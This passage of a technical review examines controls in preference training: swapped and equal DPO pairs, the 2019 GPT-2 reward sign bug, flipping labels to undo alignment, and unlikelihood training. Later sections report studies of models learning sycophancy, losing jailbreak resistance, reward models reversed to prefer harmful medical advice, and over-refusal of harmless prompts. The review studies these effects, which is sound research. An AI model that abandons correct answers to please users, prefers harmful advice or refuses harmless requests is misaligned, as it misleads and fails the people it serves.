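| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 | 25.7 | 80.0 |
| DPO, swapped | 63.2 | 22.9 | 78.6 |

Training on the ordinary pairs raised the average score by 0.4 points, and training on the swapped pairs lowered it by 0.7. Geng and colleagues conclude that the positive delta was essential, but they don't report how much scores vary between seeds in this experiment. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study of uncertainty in benchmark scores, notes that this variation is often too expensive to measure for large models. Scores also vary when the same trained model is retested. For reasoning models, Lambert lists standard deviations of 0.56 points on the ZebraLogic benchmark and 1.48 on GPQA.

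As a rough guide, if each of the eight scores varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}$, about 0.35 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. The 0.4-point gain could therefore easily be chance, and the 0.7-point loss is only suggestive. The 1.1-point gap between the two DPO runs is about twice the standard deviation, so the order of the responses probably matters, but the evidence that the model surpassed its starting point is weak.

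The ordinary pairs raised seven of the eight scores, but all eight come from one trained model, so a lucky seed could have raised several at once. IFEval alone accounts for half of the net gain. DPO on 100,000 pairs took the team four to six hours on one server, so training with five seeds would take only about a day per order.

This experiment also lacks equal pairs. Assigning the labels by coin toss would show what DPO does to this model without a delta. If the delta has equally large effects in both directions, DPO without a delta would score about 63.8, the midpoint of the two DPO scores and almost the same as the untrained model's 63.9. This is only a guess, because the effects in the heading experiment were far from symmetrical.

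### Weak responses at full scale

Two larger experiments have no swapped runs but give clearer gains. Geng and colleagues built UltraFeedback-Weak by removing every UltraFeedback response from a model rated near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. SFT on the remaining preferred responses lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

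The harm from SFT is too large to be noise, and it fits Pang and colleagues' finding that imitating UltraFeedback's preferred responses damaged a newer model. The gains from DPO are modest. GPT-4 had ranked the responses, so the supervision was not weak in every respect.

The other experiment did not use a judge. Tülu 3 is an open recipe for training chat models in which models of up to 72 billion parameters answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but took all preferred responses from Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and all dispreferred ones from the 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the official Tülu 3 preference data.

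The 0.4-point lead means little, because the team kept the best of five seeds, a practice they took from the Tülu developers. The 6-point gain is much too large to be explained by seed selection. It is less clear that the preferred responses were weak. The model that wrote them averaged 57.5, about the same as the student, but it scored 63.1 on the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the student scored 31.2. The student's rise to 42.6 on MATH could therefore be ordinary learning from a better teacher. IFEval gives better evidence for the hypothesis. The student rose from 71.3 to 78.6, although the models that wrote the preferred and dispreferred responses scored only 64.0 and 44.2.

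Other developers have found the same contrast between SFT and DPO. In the technical report *Olmo 3* (2025), SFT on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered scores on every evaluation task. DPO with those same responses as preferred and a 0.6-billion-parameter model's responses as dispreferred brought strong gains in mathematics and code.

A positive delta does not always help. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. The student's scores after DPO rose with the delta until it reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training the student to prefer the 72-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made it worse than before training. In these runs, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses, and the researchers suspect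 that the student was learning to avoid good responses from both models.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classification method. Each model is a direction in $d$-dimensional space, and it labels a random input 1 or 0 depending on which side of a dividing plane the input falls. A perfect model has the direction $\theta^*$. A model's error rate is its angle from $\theta^*$ divided by 180°, so a student with 80% accuracy is 36° off, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off.

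The argument has five steps:

1. Both teachers label the same inputs. Training raises the log-probability of the better teacher's label and lowers that of the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two terms cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements.
2. Averaged over all inputs, training moves the student along $v = \theta_w - \theta_l$, the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's, with both scaled to length 1.
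3. Part of $v$ points along $\theta^*$. In the example this part is $\cos 54° - \cos 72°$, about 0.28. It is positive whenever the preferred teacher is more accurate, however poor both teachers are.
4. The rest of $v$ points sideways and comes from the teachers' errors. It can cancel the benefit if it reinforces the student's own error, but random directions in many dimensions are nearly at right angles, so this rarely happens.
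5. The sideways part still builds up as training continues, so training has to stop in time.

The student begins to improve if

$$\kappa = (\alpha_w - \alpha_l)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\,\langle s_0, s_v\rangle > 0$$

where $\alpha_w$, $\alpha_l$ and $\alpha_0$ are the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the better teacher, the worse teacher and the student. The vectors $s_0$ and $s_v$ are the sideways parts of the student's direction (scaled to length 1) and of $v$. The first term is the useful signal and the second is the overlap between errors. With the accuracies above and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly chosen teacher pairs meet the condition.

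The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. If all the errors in the example are at right angles to each other, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%, and further training lowers it. The student can improve much more if the teachers share their errors, because shared errors cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers err in the same direction, at right angles to the student's error, accuracy can reach about 87%. Two models from one family probably make many of the same mistakes, which may help explain why such pairs work well in practice.

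The same geometry explains both controls. Swapping the teachers changes the useful component, the one along $\theta^*$, from 0.28 to −0.28. If the teachers are equally accurate, that component is zero and only the perpendicular component remains.

### What else swapping reverses

Swapping reverses every consistent difference between the two responses, including differences that have nothing to do with quality. When one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the dispreferred ones, the student can learn to imitate the first model's style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single stylistic feature predicts the label:

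$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_w - p_l|$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the shares of each model's responses that have the feature. If the preferred model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other model in 30%, bullet points alone identify the preferred response 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this bias. In one dataset, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs. In another test, formatting alone perfectly separated two models' answers to mathematics problems.

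Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on several such datasets, each from a single pair of models. Its average score fell by 0.14 points, whereas the original dataset, which used many models and a judge, raised it by 4.80. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' finding that single-pair data matched the judged data for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (55.0 against 54.8). The studies used different teachers and student sizes, so it is unclear which difference matters. Three of four students did better with responses from nine models, without a judge, than with single-pair data, which suggests that the teachers' quirks are part of the problem.

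The swapped run on Llama therefore shows that the direction of the difference between the two models matters, but not that the difference is one of quality. A delta can carry quite different traits. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. They trained OLMo-3-7B on pairs from these two models, using only the delta learning part of its preference data:

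| Training | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, before DPO | about 12% |
| DPO, 32B responses preferred | 35% |
| DPO, swapped | 0.6% |

The swapped run leaves little doubt that the direction of the preference matters here. The effect is large, and the training data contain no obvious examples of a model giving in to a user. Across 15 students trained on different pairs of teachers, the log ratio of the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. SFT on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between preferred and dispreferred responses accounts for much of the trait.

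Geng and colleagues suspected something similar in their safety tests. Training on the Qwen pairs lowered Tülu's resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round its safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. The preferred Qwen model was less resistant than the dispreferred one, at 57.6 against 71.1. But Tülu's resistance also fell, to 82.0, after training on Llama pairs in which the preferred model was more resistant, so the delta can't be the only cause. A run on equal pairs would have helped to separate the delta's effect from that of the prompts.

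A fairer test of quality would take both responses from the same model. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics in *Decomposing the Delta*, using Nemotron-4B's solutions to the same 3,500 problems. They trained Nemotron-8B on all four combinations: correct over incorrect, incorrect over correct, correct over correct, and incorrect over incorrect. The second is a swapped control for the correctness of the answer, and the last two are equal controls.

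All four runs improved on the original model's score of about 71.1%. Training on pairs that preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one did best, at 73.0%, and training on pairs of incorrect solutions did worst, at 71.9%. Even the swapped pairs helped, so at most a small part of the gain came from preferring correct answers. Lee and colleagues infer that the model learned from the quality of the reasoning. That would require the preferred solution to have consistently better reasoning, which pairing two correct or two incorrect solutions does not ensure. A simpler explanation would be that preference training on such solutions helps in general.

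### Does the preferred response matter more than the delta?

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, reach a conclusion that seems to contradict delta learning. They argue that the quality of the preferred responses largely determines how well DPO works, while that of the dispreferred ones matters much less. They also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and they averaged their results over three seeds. A reward model sorted five responses to each prompt from best to worst. With UltraFeedback prompts, the results were:

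| Preferred / dispreferred | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 12.7 | 76.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 79.3 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 78.6 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 79.5 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 80.4 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 80.8 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 80.2 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 79.0 |

Improving the preferred responses from low to best quality raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the dispreferred responses changed the score by at most 2.9. Improving the preferred responses also widens the quality gap within each pair, so Pan and colleagues varied the two factors separately. Improving the preferred responses while keeping the gap similar added 7.1 to 8.7 points, and widening the gap with the same preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

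Much of this is compatible with delta learning. Even the low-over-worst pairs doubled the AlpacaEval score. Both teams found that widening the quality gap within pairs eventually stops helping. Geng and colleagues also found that the preferred responses can be too weak. Pairs from Qwen models of 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters raised Tülu's average by only 2.1 points, about a third of the gain from the next larger pair.

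The theoretical disagreement is smaller than it looks. Pan and colleagues show that, if the two responses are drawn independently, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of preferred and dispreferred responses. If $\beta = 1$ and the dispreferred responses come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$, so the trained model is exactly as good as the preferred responses. They take this as a sign that DPO should not be expected to do much better than its preferred data.

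But they also note that $\beta$ is usually between 0.03 and 0.1, and the formula then allows a large improvement. Suppose 60% of the preferred responses are good, and 50% of both the dispreferred responses and the reference model's own responses are. When $\beta = 1$, the ratio multiplies the odds of a good response by 1.5, giving 60% good responses. When $\beta = 0.1$, it multiplies them by $1.5^{10}$, about 58, giving 98%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the formula does not limit the student to the quality of the preferred data.

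Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good response that is missing from the data. However, their proof assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. In a real network, all responses depend on the same parameters, which is how a model trained on responses with two and three headings came to write 81 headings.

The two studies partly disagree on how much it helps to keep improving preferred responses once they are better than the student's own. Geng and colleagues found that this added little to their 11-benchmark average, whereas AlpacaEval scores in the other study kept rising up to the best responses. The choice of benchmark may explain part of the difference, since GSM8K scores in the other study barely depended on the quality of the preferred response. But it doesn't explain all of it, because the weak Qwen pairs also beat the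 official Tülu data on AlpacaEval (36.1 against 32.8), even though GPT-4o had rated the Qwen pairs' preferred responses lower.

The dispute also affects how to read a swapped control. Swapping both reverses the delta and lowers the quality of the preferred responses, and either change could have made the Llama model worse. Another run could pair two answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, which would keep the preferred responses weak but remove the delta. If that run scored as badly as the swapped one, the weak preferred responses would be enough to explain the drop. If it stayed close to the Llama model's original score, the reversed delta would be the more likely cause.

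## Reversing a reward or a whole set of labels

Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in DPO reverses the preference but leaves the rest of the objective unchanged. In reinforcement learning, the mistake that reverses the reward may also reverse the KL penalty. Whether the model writes fluent but bad text or gibberish depends largely on whether that penalty still works.

### The sign error of 2019

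Researchers at OpenAI discovered this by accident. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

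where $r$ is the reward model's score. Averaged over the model's own continuations, the subtracted term is the KL penalty, $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model.

During one run, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. By then, the model continued every passage, even innocent ones, with sexually explicit text.

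Ziegler and colleagues write that the bug flipped both the reward and the KL penalty. If both terms had ended up reversed, training would have favoured text as unlike normal language as possible, but the output was fluent. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the discrepancy. The faulty code reversed the KL term, then reversed the total that contained it:

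$$R_{\text{bug}} = -\left(r + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right) = -r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

The penalty's two reversals cancelled out, so only the score stayed reversed.

| Error in the code | What training maximises | Expected text |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ | fluent, highly rated |
| Total reversed | $-\mathbb{E}[r] + \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ | gibberish |
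| KL term and total both reversed (2019) | $-\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$ | fluent, rated as low as possible |

Reversing only the total reward usually produces gibberish because random text has an enormous KL divergence from the reference model. The continuations were 24 tokens long. If the model always wrote one string whose tokens each had a one-in-a-million chance under the reference model, the divergence would be $24 \times \ln(10^6)$, or about 330. In the normal runs for positive tone, the team kept the divergence at about 10.

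With the penalty intact, the best possible solution to the reversed problem is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 0.1% of the reference model's continuations are explicit and score −3, everything else scores 0, and $\beta = 0.3$. The reversed reward multiplies the odds of explicit text by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so its share rises to about 96%. A random string might also score −3, but if its original probability was $10^{-100}$, its probability is still negligible after the same multiplication.

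The team wanted cheerful text, but it instructed labellers to treat explicit or offensive content as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The reversed reward therefore led the model to the kind of text that labellers rated lowest, rather than to text that was simply gloomy.

A reward with the correct sign can also produce gibberish without a KL penalty. When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty from a run that rewarded positive sentiment, the model wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Lambert describes nonsensical text as a typical result of optimising a reward too hard.

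In DPO, swapping the labels is also safer than reversing the sign of the loss. Let $z = \beta(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)$, using the original labels. The swapped loss is $-\log\sigma(-z)$. Its slope, $\sigma(z)$, shrinks towards zero as $z$ falls, so the updates get smaller once the model has learned the reversed preference. The sign-reversed loss is $\log\sigma(z)$. Its slope approaches 1 as $z$ falls, so training keeps pushing $z$ lower.

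### Flipping every label in HH-RLHF

In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) first trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, with DPO on HH-RLHF's original labels. They then deliberately flipped all the labels and trained both this aligned model and the base model on them for one pass, with the same settings.

The loss fell faster for the aligned model. Within 100 updates, its margin (the log-probability of the originally preferred response minus that of the dispreferred one) was close to the base model's. Im and Li conclude that further training can easily undo alignment.

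The fast fall in loss is not evidence that the aligned model learned new harmful behaviour. Suppose the first round of DPO had raised the margin by 50 and training on the flipped labels then lowered it by 50. With $\beta = 0.01$, as in the experiment, and the aligned model as the reference, the loss on the flipped labels would fall from 0.69 to 0.47, but the margin would only have returned to its value before alignment. To reach the same loss, the base model would have to lower its margin by 50 from where it started.

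Im and Li explain the speed differently, arguing that preference training moves the model's internal representations of preferred and dispreferred examples further apart, which makes a new rule for telling them apart easier to learn. They prove that the guaranteed rate of learning rises with this distance in a simplified case where only the last layer is trainable. They also tested this explanation on yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement, such as one expressing a political or religious view. Models already trained on the correct answers learned the flipped answers faster than the base model did.

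However, each of these tests flipped the same preference that the model had just learned, so the loss would fall faster whether the model was undoing its earlier training or learning more easily. To separate these explanations, a researcher could align a model on one topic and flip the labels on another. A faster fall in loss would then support the representation-based account, since there would be little earlier training on that topic to undo.

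The simplest interpretation of the first 100 updates is that they undid the alignment, because the margin returned to roughly its value before alignment. A margin well below the base model's would be better evidence that the model had learned something new, but it still would not show that the model had become harmful, because the HH-RLHF experiment compared log-probabilities, not written answers.

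### Reversing a reward model with 1,000 pairs

Reversed labels can also change the reward model itself. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026), Puri and Prakash fine-tuned two strong open reward models, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. Each is a language model whose final layer outputs one score for a whole response instead of probabilities for the next token.

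Each run used 1,000 pairs of sound and harmful advice, either all medical or all financial, with the harmful answer labelled as preferred. For example, one harmful answer tells a parent that a two-year-old's first seizure usually needs no urgent care. The two answers in each pair were similar in length and hedging. A different language model wrote the 799 test pairs, which reduces the chance that the reward models had merely learned the first writer's style. The test pairs covered eight domains, including law, sports and relationships, seven of which were absent from each run's training data.

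As a control, Puri and Prakash trained the same reward models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was preferred. The results for the Llama-based model were:

| Training | Harmful advice scored higher (%) | Average score, harmful minus sound | Harmful answers to open-ended questions scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | −37.1 | 0.5 |
| Polite medical answers preferred | 9.5 | −3.0 | 0.1 |
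| Harmful medical advice preferred | 87.6 | +2.6 | 16.9 |
| Harmful financial advice preferred | 97.6 | +3.6 | 36.9 |

In the seven domains it had not trained on, the model preferred harmful advice in 86.0% of pairs after medical training and 97.3% after financial training. The reversal was weakest for relationship advice after medical training, where the model preferred the harmful answer 55% of the time. The Qwen-based model gave similar overall results.

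The control, training on politeness alone, shrank the average gap between scores for harmful and sound advice from 37 points to 3. Harmful training shifted the gap about 6 points further, past zero, so about 85% of the total shift also occurred in the control. But a reward model's ranking depends only on which score is higher, so the remaining 15% was enough to reverse most of the rankings.

The model's activations showed the same two changes. In the original model, the activations for sound and harmful answers were about 28° apart at the last token, where the model computes its score. Training on either politeness or harmful advice reduced this angle to about 4°. Only the harmful data then rotated the activations slightly further, so that harmful answers scored higher. After 10 of 63 updates, the activations had moved much closer together, but the model still preferred harmful advice in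 fewer than 10% of pairs. Puri and Prakash attribute the compression to narrow fine-tuning and the reversal to the harmful content.

But politeness is an imperfect control for harm. The polite answers were 29% longer than their alternatives, hedged more, and often left out specific causes or treatments. The harmful test answers also tended to hedge more and to be reassuring, which may explain why the control model preferred some of them. When Puri and Prakash trained all the model's parameters instead of a small set of added ones, the control's preference for harmful advice rose to 19.4%, still far below the 92.6% produced by the harmful medical training.

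A closer control would use the same harmful pairs with labels assigned by coin toss. The loss would be lowest when both answers got the same score, so training should also shrink the gap, but without a consistent push towards harm. The original labels would be less useful as a control because, if the training pairs began with gaps of about 37 points in favour of the sound answers, the loss would be practically zero and the model would barely change.

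Even after the reversal, the Llama-based model still usually preferred the aligned answer on the eight open-ended questions from the emergent misalignment research. It lost only about 5 points overall on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, and 7 to 11 points on the safety part. It seems to have learned to prefer plausible bad advice rather than harm in general.

Puri and Prakash also argue that reward models are easier to reverse than language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same pairs with DPO, and the share of test pairs in which it gave the harmful answer the higher average log-probability per token rose from 24.8% to at most 71.2%. This comparison is uneven because DPO changes probabilities relative to the reference model, so a language model can learn the reversed preference by that measure and still assign a higher probability to the sound answer. On the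 open-ended questions, none of the 800 answers from the DPO models was misaligned, compared with 1.2% to 8% after SFT on the harmful answers.

Puri and Prakash also did not train a language model to maximise the reversed scores. Doing so could produce an outcome like the 2019 incident, but this would depend on the scale of the reward as well as its direction. If the gaps between scores are about a tenth of their former size and $\beta$ stays the same, the KL penalty restricts the model much more strongly. Rescaling the rewards to a fixed variance, as Ziegler and colleagues did, would remove this protection.

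### Repeating the control with original labels

The politeness control changes the responses as well as the preference. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* keeps the pairs and changes only some of the labels. The researchers revised an automatic labelling method for safety data, which reversed 65 labels in a set of 465 pairs. They trained Gemma-4-12B-it, an open model from Google, with DPO on the new labels using five random seeds, then repeated all five runs with the original labels.

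One of their measures was the refusal rate on 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|
| Before DPO | 45.19 |
| DPO on original labels, average of five runs | 43.81 |
| DPO on revised labels, average of five runs | 40.82 |

Training on the revised labels reduced refusals by 4.37 percentage points compared with the untrained model. Training on the original labels reduced them by 1.38 points, so revising the labels accounted for the other 2.99 points (95% interval 1.82 to 4.15). On toxic prompts, the refusal rate was nearly the same with either set of labels.

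Repeating the runs with different seeds mattered. The reduction was between 3.03 and 3.64 points for four of the seeds but only 1.36 for the fifth. A researcher who had trained one model per set of labels, using only the fifth seed, would have found less than half of the average effect.

The researchers ran five more original-label controls on a subset of 443 pairs, in which the revision had reversed 61 labels. The difference grew to 4.14 points, with an interval of 3.89 to 4.39. This interval excludes the first estimate, even though the two sets of pairs are almost the same. More seeds reduce the uncertainty from random variation in training, but to measure how much the result depends on the choice of pairs, the researchers would need to repeat the comparison on several samples of pairs.

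This control isolates the effect of changing the labels. It doesn't establish which labels were better, since a lower refusal rate is only one part of good behaviour.

### As a model organism and as a control

Reversing labels can produce a useful model organism when the labels track a clear difference, such as the one between sound and harmful advice. The reversed reward models have a strong, measurable trait that extends beyond their training domain. Flipped HH-RLHF is less promising because its labels mix helpfulness with harmlessness and are often unreliable. Researchers must also check which trait the model acquired, since reversing a reward for cheerful writing produced explicit text.

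Reversal is useful as a control because both runs use exactly the same prompts and responses. But like other swapped runs, it reverses the supposed cause rather than removing it, so researchers also need a run on randomly assigned labels. Reversal works best from a starting model that has not already trained on the original labels. Otherwise, much of the measured effect may come from undoing that training.

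## Unlikelihood training: penalising unwanted text

The best-known form of penalty training is unlikelihood training, which researchers introduced in 2019 to stop language models from repeating themselves.

### The repetition problem

In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues trained a language model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue passages it hadn't seen. With greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, about 44% of the four-word sequences in the model's continuations were repeats, compared with 0.6% in text written by people. Given the start of a sentence about a song with lyrics in several languages, the model named a few languages and then wrote "Portuguese" over and over.

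They blamed the ordinary training loss, for two reasons. It improves the probabilities of all tokens on average, but greedy decoding depends only on the top-ranked token. It also trains the model only on human text, so the model never gets corrected on its own mistakes.

### The loss

Unlikelihood training adds a penalty for a chosen set of unwanted tokens at each step:

$$\ell_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_t} \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

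Here $\mathcal{C}_t$ is the set of unwanted tokens at step $t$. Each term is zero when the token's probability is zero and grows as the probability approaches one. Welleck and colleagues multiply this penalty by a weight $\alpha$ and add it to the ordinary loss on the correct next token.

In the token-level version, the unwanted tokens are all the earlier words in the passage, except the correct next word. This is crude, but it needs no labels. The sequence-level version works on the model's own text:

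1. Take the first 50 words of a passage and have the model write the next 100.
2. Mark every word that belongs to a repeated sequence.
3. Apply the penalty to the marked words only.

About half of the updates use this penalty and the rest use the loss from the model's original training. Because the data are on-policy, the penalty applies to repetitions that the model itself produces.

### What the penalty does to each token

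A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token and converts the logits $a_i$ into probabilities with $p_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$. If $c$ is the only unwanted token, its probability responds to the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_c} = p_c(1-p_c), \qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial a_i} = -p_c\,p_i \quad (i \neq c)$$

The loss $-\log(1-p_c)$ has slope $1/(1-p_c)$ with respect to $p_c$. Multiplying the slopes gives the gradient, and training moves each logit in the opposite direction:

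$$\text{push on } a_c = -p_c, \qquad \text{push on } a_i = +\,p_c\,\frac{p_i}{1-p_c}$$

The unwanted token goes down in proportion to its own probability. The other tokens share an equal push upwards, in proportion to theirs.

Suppose a model has already written "We're going to crash" several times and has three options for the next word after "We're going to". One update with a step size of 1 has these effects:

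| Next word | Probability before | Push on the logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| crash (unwanted) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| land | 0.30 | +0.45 | 0.51 |
| swim | 0.10 | +0.15 | 0.13 |

"Land" was three times as likely as "swim" and is now four times as likely, although the penalty contains no information that "land" is the better continuation.

The push fades as the unwanted word becomes less likely. When "crash" has a probability of 1%, the push on its logit is only −0.01. Reversing the sign of the SFT loss instead gives a push of $-(1-p_c)$, which strengthens from −0.40 at a probability of 60% to −0.99 at 1%. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) proves that the unlikelihood push also fades for a group of unwanted tokens penalised together, because the sizes of all the pushes add up to twice the group's combined probability.

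The penalty's push on any logit never exceeds $p_c$, even when the model is very confident, though some recent papers describe the penalty as unstable in that case. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the instability to the push on the other tokens, which contains a factor $p_c/(1-p_c)$ that grows without limit as $p_c$ approaches one. That factor is multiplied by $p_i$, which can't be larger than $1-p_c$, so the product can't exceed $p_c$. The loss itself becomes infinite at $p_c = 1$, so *Pivot-SD* (2026) keeps the probability slightly below one in its calculations.

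A more serious problem is that the penalty is strongest on the tokens the model is most confident about. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that these are often trivial, such as punctuation and spaces.

### Results on repetition

Both versions reduced repetition, and the sequence-level penalty worked better. The table also gives results for beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most likely one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts human text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 corresponds to choosing evenly among 25 words.

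| Training | Repeated four-word sequences, greedy (%) | Repeated, beam search (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 44.2 | 52.3 | 25.64 |
| Token-level penalty | 28.3 | 33.6 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7 | 1.9 | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8 | 1.3 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6 | 0.6 | – |

The sequence-level stage took only 1,500 updates. Crowdworkers preferred the model trained with both penalties to the ordinary one in 41 of 50 comparisons, but they preferred the real Wikipedia text to its output 64% of the time.

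Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 with the sequence-level penalty, which cut its repetition from 50.6% to 4.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same articles only reduced it to 46.0%, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. However, perplexity was worse with the penalty, at 18.5 compared with 15.8 after ordinary fine-tuning.

Another of their experiments is close to a negative control. They penalised a random 10% of the words the model wrote, rather than repeated words. On validation data, this reduced greedy repetition from 42.9% to 25.3%, compared with 13.0% when they penalised repeats. Random penalties therefore achieved nearly 60% of the reduction that penalising repeats did. But the model's greedy text was so repetitive that many of the randomly chosen words belonged to repeats, so this run still partly penalised repetition.

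With greedy decoding, penalising a random 90% of the words left repetition about the same as without a penalty, at 43.4%, and halved the number of different words in the continuations, from 10,600 to 5,300. Penalising almost every word gave the model little information about which ones were the problem.

### Dialogue and translation

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) applied the loss to chatbots. On a dataset of long answers to questions, the loss reduced repetition within an answer from 61.7% to 5.5%. But penalising one fault could make another worse. In conversations based on Wikipedia passages, penalising copying roughly halved it but raised repetition within a reply from 1.4% to 3.7%.

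Their experiment on contradictions is closer to training on dispreferred responses. They used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory, trained a chatbot normally on the consistent ones, and penalised every token in the contradictory ones. The perplexity of contradictory replies rose from 12.5 to 248.9, while that of ordinary conversation hardly changed (11.4 to 11.9). Given a neutral and a contradictory reply, the original model assigned the neutral one a higher probability in only 18% of cases, compared with 78% after training.

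Training made "I love running" very unlikely after a speaker said they didn't like running, but more likely than before if the speaker had said they did. The model had therefore learned more than a list of bad sentences. The effect was weaker in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5. These tests measured the probabilities of given replies, so they don't show how often the chatbot would contradict itself when writing its own.

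In *Unlikelihood Tuning on Negative Samples Amazingly Improves Zero-Shot Translation*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2023) used the penalty on models that translate between many languages. The models had trained only on translations into and out of English, with a tag for the target language. When asked to translate, say, French into German, they often ignored the tag and wrote in the wrong language.

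To make negative examples, Zan and colleagues kept each translation but replaced its language tag with a different one, so an English sentence might carry the German tag. They penalised every token in these examples and continued ordinary training on the correct ones. On a test with five languages, the share of translations in the wrong language fell from 62.2% to 2.2%. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 7.6 to 16.7. The comparison model had the same number of extra updates without the penalty, so further training alone can't explain the gain.

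These uses are now largely historical. Random sampling avoids most repetition. When Welleck and colleagues sampled from their ordinary model, using only the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, only 1.5% of the four-word sequences were repeats. Developers of chat models now mostly discourage bad replies with DPO or reinforcement learning, and users can use the prompt to ask for a reply in a particular language.

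Researchers have also tried unlikelihood training during pretraining with human preferences, and it is still used in more specialised roles. *Structural Automata*, for example, uses it in a system that translates sentences into a formal language. A program checks the 32 most likely next tokens, and the loss penalises those that the grammar forbids, so there is no doubt about which tokens are wrong.

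### Why whole responses are harder to penalise

Most tokens in a bad response are fine. Suppose we penalise a model for the sentence "The first moon landing took place in 1968", in which it gave "in" a probability of 0.9 and "1968" a probability of 0.05. The penalty then pushes against "in" 18 times as strongly as against the wrong year. It would target the error better if the model had been confident of the wrong year, which is more likely with on-policy responses.

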